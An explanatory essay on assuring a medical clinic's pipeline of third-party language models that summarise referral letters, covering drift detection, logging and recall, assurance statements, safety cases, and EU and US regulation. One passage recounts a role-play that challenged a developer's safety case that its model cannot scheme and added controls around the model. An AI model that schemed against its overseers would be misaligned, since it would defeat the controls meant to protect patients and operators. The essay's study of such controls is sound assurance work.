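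The average and the limits should come from a period when the clinic had no reason to suspect a problem. If the program recalculated them every week, a slow decline would lower the limits too and never cross them. The clinic should set new limits only after it has deliberately accepted a new version.

When an alarm sounds, staff can work through the likely causes in order of effort.

1. Send the same letters again. A normal result suggests chance or an intermittent fault.
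2. Check whether anyone at the clinic changed the instructions, software or scanner.
3. Look in the logs for a new model name, fallbacks or unusual token counts, and read the provider's status page and change log.
4. Send the letters to another host of the same model, if there is one. If its results are normal, the first host is the likely cause.
5. Switch to the other host or hold new letters for human review until the count recovers.

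The fixed letters won't reveal every problem. Users noticed both of Anthropic's quality incidents before the company's own tests did. The clinic should give specialists a quick way to report a wrong summary, and record the letter's number with each report. Two reports about missing allergies in one week may deserve attention even if the chart looks normal.

### Logs that make a correction possible

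An alarm is the clinic's signal to stop relying on a model. To correct the summaries it has already sent out, the clinic also needs records of which service processed each letter, and it has to start keeping them before anything goes wrong.

| What to record for each request | What it can show later |
|---|---|
| Letter number, time and the specialist who received the summary | Which summaries to correct and whom to tell |
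| Model requested, model named in the reply and the list of attempts | Whether a fallback answered |
| Host, processing region and system fingerprint, where available | Whether the fault affected only some machines |
| Settings and the version of the clinic's instructions | Whether the clinic caused the change itself |
| Token counts and the reason the model stopped | Whether the model lost part of a letter or broke off early |
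| The scan and every model's output | What the right answer was and where the error began |

Bricken and colleagues warn operators not to build such records from the name of the model they requested, because the records will be wrong whenever a fallback model answers.

### What a recall involves: the Massachusetts drug laboratories

ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories that discover faulty work to consider its effect on earlier results and, where necessary, to notify customers and recall the work. Massachusetts had to do this on a very large scale because of Annie Dookhan, a chemist who tested suspected drugs for criminal cases at a state laboratory in Boston from 2003. She reported results for samples she had only looked at, and contaminated some so that they would test positive. She processed several times as many samples as a typical colleague. Managers took her off testing in 2011 after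 learning that she had removed samples from the evidence room without permission. The state closed the laboratory in August 2012, and she pleaded guilty the following year.

A review for the governor listed more than 40,000 people whose cases she might have affected. The laboratory's records showed which certificates she had signed, but nobody could tell which samples she had tested properly. In *Commonwealth v. Scott* (2014), the state's Supreme Judicial Court ruled that defendants seeking to withdraw guilty pleas did not have to prove misconduct in their own case if she had signed the certificate. They still had to show that knowing about her misconduct might have changed their decision to plead guilty.

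Reviewing so many cases one by one proved too slow. In *Bridgeman v. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017), the court told prosecutors to drop every case that they would not or could not retry. It also found the prosecutors' earlier letters inadequate and ordered better notices for the remaining defendants. In April 2017 it dismissed more than 21,000 cases, almost six years after managers took Dookhan off testing. Many of the defendants had already served their sentences.

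A second scandal led to an even broader recall. Sonja Farak, a chemist at the state's laboratory in Amherst, took drugs from the laboratory for years. She used up the reference drugs that chemists compared their samples against, and she tampered with samples assigned to colleagues. In 2018 the court therefore dismissed convictions that relied on her certificates, and those based on any drugs the laboratory had tested from 2009 until her arrest in 2013, whichever chemist had signed the certificate.

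The clinic faces the same decision about how widely to recall results. If its logs show which model wrote each summary, it can start with the summaries from the faulty model. If it can't tell good results from bad within a group, it has to recheck the whole group. If the fault lies in something that several models share, such as the scanner or the list of correct answers used to test them, recalling one model's work isn't enough.

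### Twenty days at the clinic

Suppose the clinic discovers that for the past 20 days, its gateway has sent some summary requests to a fallback model that nobody at the clinic had tested. The daily letters showed nothing, because none of them happened to trigger the fallback. At 10,000 letters a month, the clinic has processed about 6,700 letters in that time. The number of summaries to review is

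letters per day × days of delay × share affected.

If the pipeline produced 333 summaries a day for 20 days and the fallback model wrote 5% of them, about 330 need review. At three minutes each, that would take staff about 17 hours. Without a record of which model wrote each summary, they would have to read all 6,700, which would take about 335 hours. The number to review also grows in proportion to the time before detection, so finding the problem after four days would have left about 67.

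1. Switch off the fallback, or hold every letter that triggers it, so that the list stops growing.
2. Set the start of the period at the last date on which the clinic knows the service was working as intended. The date of the alarm or the first complaint is too late.
3. Select the affected letters from the logs. If the provider's invoice lists usage by model, compare its totals with the log to see whether any requests are missing.
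4. Put urgent referrals and patients with appointments in the next few days first, followed by letters that mention high-risk medicines such as warfarin.
5. Have staff read each scan before they look at the summary. Mark every wrong summary as withdrawn, send the correction to the specialist, and ask whether anyone has acted on the mistake. If someone has, the clinic should phone, because an email may sit unread.
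6. Count the errors. At the clinic's usual residual error of 2.5%, about 8 of the 330 summaries would have been wrong anyway. If staff find 40, the fallback model is clearly worse on these letters, and the clinic should keep it switched off.

Rerunning the 330 letters through the original model can work, and may be quicker, if the gateway switched models because of a rate limit or an outage. But if a safety classifier blocked the letters, sending the same request again will produce another refusal, according to Bricken and colleagues' guide.

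If the provider changed the model without changing its name, the clinic can't use the log to narrow the search, because every reply would list the same model name. Any of the 6,700 letters could then be affected. The clinic could process them all again with a model it has recently tested and have staff read the letters for which the extracted facts differ. If the facts differed for 10% of the letters, staff would have 670 to read, which would take about 34 hours. As with the comparison of hosts, they should also read a random sample of the rest.

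## What the operator can state, and who is responsible

Suppose a hospital group wants to send its patients to the clinic and asks whether it can rely on the AI summaries. The clinic needs to answer with a statement specific enough that someone else could show it to be wrong. The group could not check a statement like "We test our models thoroughly."

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act in the physical world, lists what such a statement should contain: what the system can do, for which tasks and under which conditions, which criteria it has met, which evidence and assumptions support this, and which changes would call for restrictions or new tests. Xia and colleagues add that evidence for such decisions depends more on its scope, coverage and traceability than on numerical calibration alone.

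### A model statement for the clinic

The statement below covers three months. Each month, staff checked 70 randomly chosen real letters against the scans. The results are invented, like the clinic's other figures.

| Statement | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|
| This statement covers 28,800 of the 30,000 referral letters the clinic received from 1 September to 30 November 2026. It excludes letters of more than ten pages and letters not in English, which staff summarised themselves. | Intake records |
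| Four outside models transcribed the letters, extracted the facts, wrote the summaries and checked them. An annex lists their names, dated versions, hosts and settings. | Request logs for all four models, but an attestation only for the transcription model |
| Staff compared 210 randomly chosen summaries with the scans and found errors in five, or 2.4% (95% range: 0.8% to 5.5%). This does not show that the clinic meets its limit of 1%. | Random sample of real letters, and a written list of what counts as an error |
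| None of the five errors could have changed a patient's treatment, but the sample cannot rule out a rate of such errors as high as 1.4%. | The same sample, judged by two specialists |
| A program compared every dose with the transcription, a model checked each summary, and staff read every letter that either check held back. In a separate test, the checking model caught 50 of 100 real errors. | Software records and the test results |
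| The clinic detected no change in any model during this period. | Daily control letters, request logs and providers' change logs |
| The statement expires on 28 February 2027. It ends sooner if the clinic learns of a change to a model, host, setting or instruction, if a control chart raises an alarm that staff cannot explain, or if more than 30% of letters are handwritten. | Change logs, control charts and intake records |

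The statement "We found no harmful errors" would be accurate but misleading. The clinic estimated earlier that about 67 potentially harmful letters reach specialists each month. If that is still true, a random sample of 210 letters would contain none of them about a quarter of the time.

The evidence about which models answered is also weak. For three of the four, the clinic relies on the names in the replies and on its contracts. Kim and colleagues reserve the lowest of their four assurance grades for systems that the assessor had too little access to evaluate, a distinction they borrow from financial auditing. The other three grades require adequate access and range from failing the industry's baseline to meeting best practice. The grades apply to whole systems, but the clinic could write "not verified, no access" beside the three model names in its annex, so that nobody mistakes missing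 evidence for a good result.

A clinic should decide which kinds of letters to exclude before it sees the results, and should report how many it excluded, in this case 1,200. If it chose the exclusions afterward, it could reach almost any error rate by leaving out difficult letters.

The hospital group could then check the work by asking how the clinic drew the 210 letters and having its own doctor reread 30 of them, under suitable confidentiality rules. Most of the 30 should be letters that staff marked as correct, because any error they missed would mean 2.4% is too low.

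### The argument behind the statement

The table lists claims and evidence but not the reasoning that connects them. An assurance case supplies that reasoning as a structured argument, breaking a claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Engineers call an assurance case a safety case when its main claim is that a system is safe.

The clinic's claim about its error rate depends on three others: staff chose the letters at random, the readers recognised errors when they saw them, and the pipeline stayed the same for three months. The clinic can support these with the record of the draw, the readers' results on planted errors, and the logs and control charts. It should then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step in the argument. For example, staff may have replaced a few illegible letters with easier ones.

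*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes building safety cases from reusable modules, changing only the specific claims and evidence for each new system. An operator might hope to use a developer's safety case for a model as one of these modules.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried this in a 12-week role-play, described in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). Their imaginary company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work beside people and wanted to use Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals against people's wishes. The team doubted that this case was relevant to RobotCorp and found defeaters it could not resolve.

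The team therefore limited the model to one department and designed extra controls around it. Instead of deciding whether to deploy the model, the team considered the less critical decision of whether to invest in more controls and evidence. The trial involved no real product, and one of the researchers had led an earlier critical review of the same safety case, so the trial provides only one informed opinion about that case. Operators will rarely be able to do even this much, because developers do not currently offer safety cases for use as components, according to Barrett and colleagues.

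### Testing the step from component to pipeline

To argue that its pipeline is accurate because each model passed a test, the clinic needs the rest of the pipeline to guarantee the conditions of each test. Engineers call this assume–guarantee reasoning.

| Model | Test result | Condition of the test | Does the pipeline meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 99.5% of letters right | All letters were typed | No, a fifth are handwritten |
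| Extraction | 98% right | The transcriptions were correct | Not always |
| Summary | 97% right | The list of facts was complete | Not if extraction drops the reason a medicine was stopped |
| Checking | 70% of errors caught | The errors were planted in random letters | No, real errors are more common in confusing letters |

The first row shows how much a failed condition can matter. A test on typed letters provides no evidence about the other fifth, so in the worst case all of those could be wrong. The test then supports only this upper limit on the share of wrong transcriptions:

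0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.4%.

The clinic believes the true figure is about 1%, but only because it has tested handwritten letters too.

The other conditions also matter. Although none of the models' individual scores had changed, the clinic's estimate of its residual error rose from 1.8% to 3.5% when it allowed for transcription errors that the checker can't detect and mistakes that the models share.

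*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) likewise concludes that evidence about a model can't establish that the deployed system is robust, because failures may also come from the data, other software, output controls or the way people use the system. One practitioner told the researchers that failures are "rarely isolated to the model". *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats combining evidence about components into a defensible claim about the whole system as an unsolved scientific problem.

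The clinic can avoid much of this problem by basing its accuracy claim on the 210 letters that went through the whole pipeline. It can use evidence about individual models for narrower claims, such as where errors begin or whether a model has changed. Two pieces of evidence may still share a weakness. For example, if the same people decided the correct answers for the random sample and the control letters, one misunderstood abbreviation could affect both.

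Someone also has to sign the statement. Barrett and colleagues worry that AI can now write safety cases that look coherent but that nobody understands. They suggest testing whether the person who decides can explain the case, reason about it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They have drafted such tests but not tried them. The clinic could, for example, ask its medical director which figures in the statement would probably change if a host began shrinking the scans.

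### What European law requires of suppliers

Under the EU AI Act, the "provider" of an AI system is usually the organisation that puts it on the market or into service under its own name. For a pipeline, that will often be the operator, and the companies that sell it models are its suppliers. The Act's strictest duties concern high-risk systems, including many used in recruitment, education and credit assessment. The clinic would need legal advice on whether its pipeline counts as high-risk.

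The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, as amended in July 2026, requires a written agreement between the operator of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model or service for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the operator needs to comply with the Act. Publishers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model, so developers of open-weight language models can't rely on the exemption.

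An operator can also turn a general-purpose AI system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose. The original provider must then share documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The clinic should look for such a clause before it builds anything.

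These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. One reason for the delay was to have standards and guidelines ready before the obligations apply.

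When the duties do apply, they may reach only the clinic's direct suppliers. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, notes that an operator can't sign an agreement with a company it doesn't know about. He recommends that the duty follow existing contracts, with each supplier obtaining what it needs from its own suppliers. A clinic that buys through a gateway would then ask the gateway, but the Act contains little about what the gateway could demand from the host or developer. Schnurr adds that operators must keep only the logs they control, and that they usually can't access logs on the supplier's side of an API. His paper proposes limits on suppliers' duties, and it appeared in a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

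Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, whether or not the final system is high-risk. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) explains that these developers must give companies building on their models high-level information about the model, its development and the origin of its data. Only regulators can require fuller documentation, such as a detailed account of training and the reasons for design choices. A code of practice adds a standard form for model details, but signing the code is voluntary and customers learn little more from the form. The paper breaks the Act's technical requirements for recruitment tools into 488 questions, some of which an operator can't answer without its supplier's help.

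This documentation would give the clinic useful background on a model's limits and intended uses. It would not show which copy a particular host is running or how well the model reads handwriting.

Liability law also applies if a patient is harmed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, to makers of defective components and software. This gives suppliers a reason to be careful, but it doesn't provide an operator with evidence about their products before something goes wrong.

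### American rules for banks and large developers

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US banking regulators issued in April 2026, comes closer to the clinic's problem. It says that a bank may not receive a purchased model's code, data or method, but should still apply the same principles. The bank should understand the model's design and performance, have its own staff or outsiders validate it, and keep comparing its outputs with real outcomes. The guidance also says banks should assess the combined risk of models that depend on each other or share data and assumptions.

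However, the guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The OCC, one of the three regulators, confirms in *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) that the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. A bank with a pipeline of language models can use the principles, but it can't claim that regulators have endorsed them for this use. The guidance also doesn't require the vendor to disclose anything.

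An Illinois law that the governor signed in July places an audit duty directly on developers. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) explains that, from 1 January 2028, companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and cannot have a financial interest in the company. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill.

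An operator will therefore be able to read an outside auditor's judgement of a developer's internal controls, which no customer could obtain alone. But the audit covers compliance with rules on catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, in one of a few specified ways. A model could misread one dose in ten without affecting the audit's result. The law does not cover hosts and gateways that train no such models, and the clinic could not sue under it because only the state's Attorney General can enforce it. Latham & Watkins also expect few auditors to qualify at first, since financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and AI researchers may lack auditing experience.

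### Who should carry the burden

One argument for making operators responsible is that they know how the models' outputs will be used. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use them. A developer can't tell whether a misread digit will affect a shopping list or a warfarin dose. The clinic chose the models, sees the letters and decides which summaries a person must read. Schnurr adds that if suppliers find their duties uncertain or excessive, they may refuse to serve high-risk uses such as medicine, where AI could do a lot of good. Suppliers with many customers could also receive a large number of vague requests for information.

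One argument for making suppliers responsible is that they can do things operators can't. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* notes that developers have expertise, testing resources and bargaining power that their customers lack. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* objects to placing the whole burden on any one party, because that party would be liable for things it neither knows about nor controls. According to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), employers are already in this position. They are liable under US law if hiring software discriminates, but often can't see the data or weights they need to evaluate it. Each company in the chain can also claim to comply with the rules while the combined system discriminates. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025)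 warns that unless companies disclose who supplies whom, they may blame each other.

Suppliers have serious reasons to limit disclosure. Source code, weights and internal documents may be trade secrets, and competitors could exploit detailed performance figures. Schnurr also notes that attackers could use information about vulnerabilities and security measures. Anthropic gave a similar reason for hiding its limits on Claude Fable 5.

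These reasons justify keeping weights and unpatched vulnerabilities secret, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold the version and precision of the model that answered and the date it last changed, which the clinic most needs to know. Some suppliers already publish part of this information, such as DeepSeek in its change log and Anthropic in its fallback records. For more sensitive information, Schnurr suggests confidential exchanges between the two companies, or disclosure to a regulator or trusted third party that can check it for the customer. The AI Act does not yet provide a separate legal basis for sending information to a regulator or third party instead of the operator.

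A reasonable division would make each party responsible for what it controls. If a host serves an 8-bit copy under a contract for full precision, the host should pay for the resulting errors. If the clinic never tested with handwritten letters, it should bear the cost of errors a test would have revealed. The hardest case is a genuine, unchanged model that passes careful tests and then misreads a dose. Both companies may be blameless, and a contract can only settle in advance how they share the cost. The patient should not have to wait while they work that out, so the clinic should answer to the patient for the whole summary, as a laboratory does for results it obtains from others.
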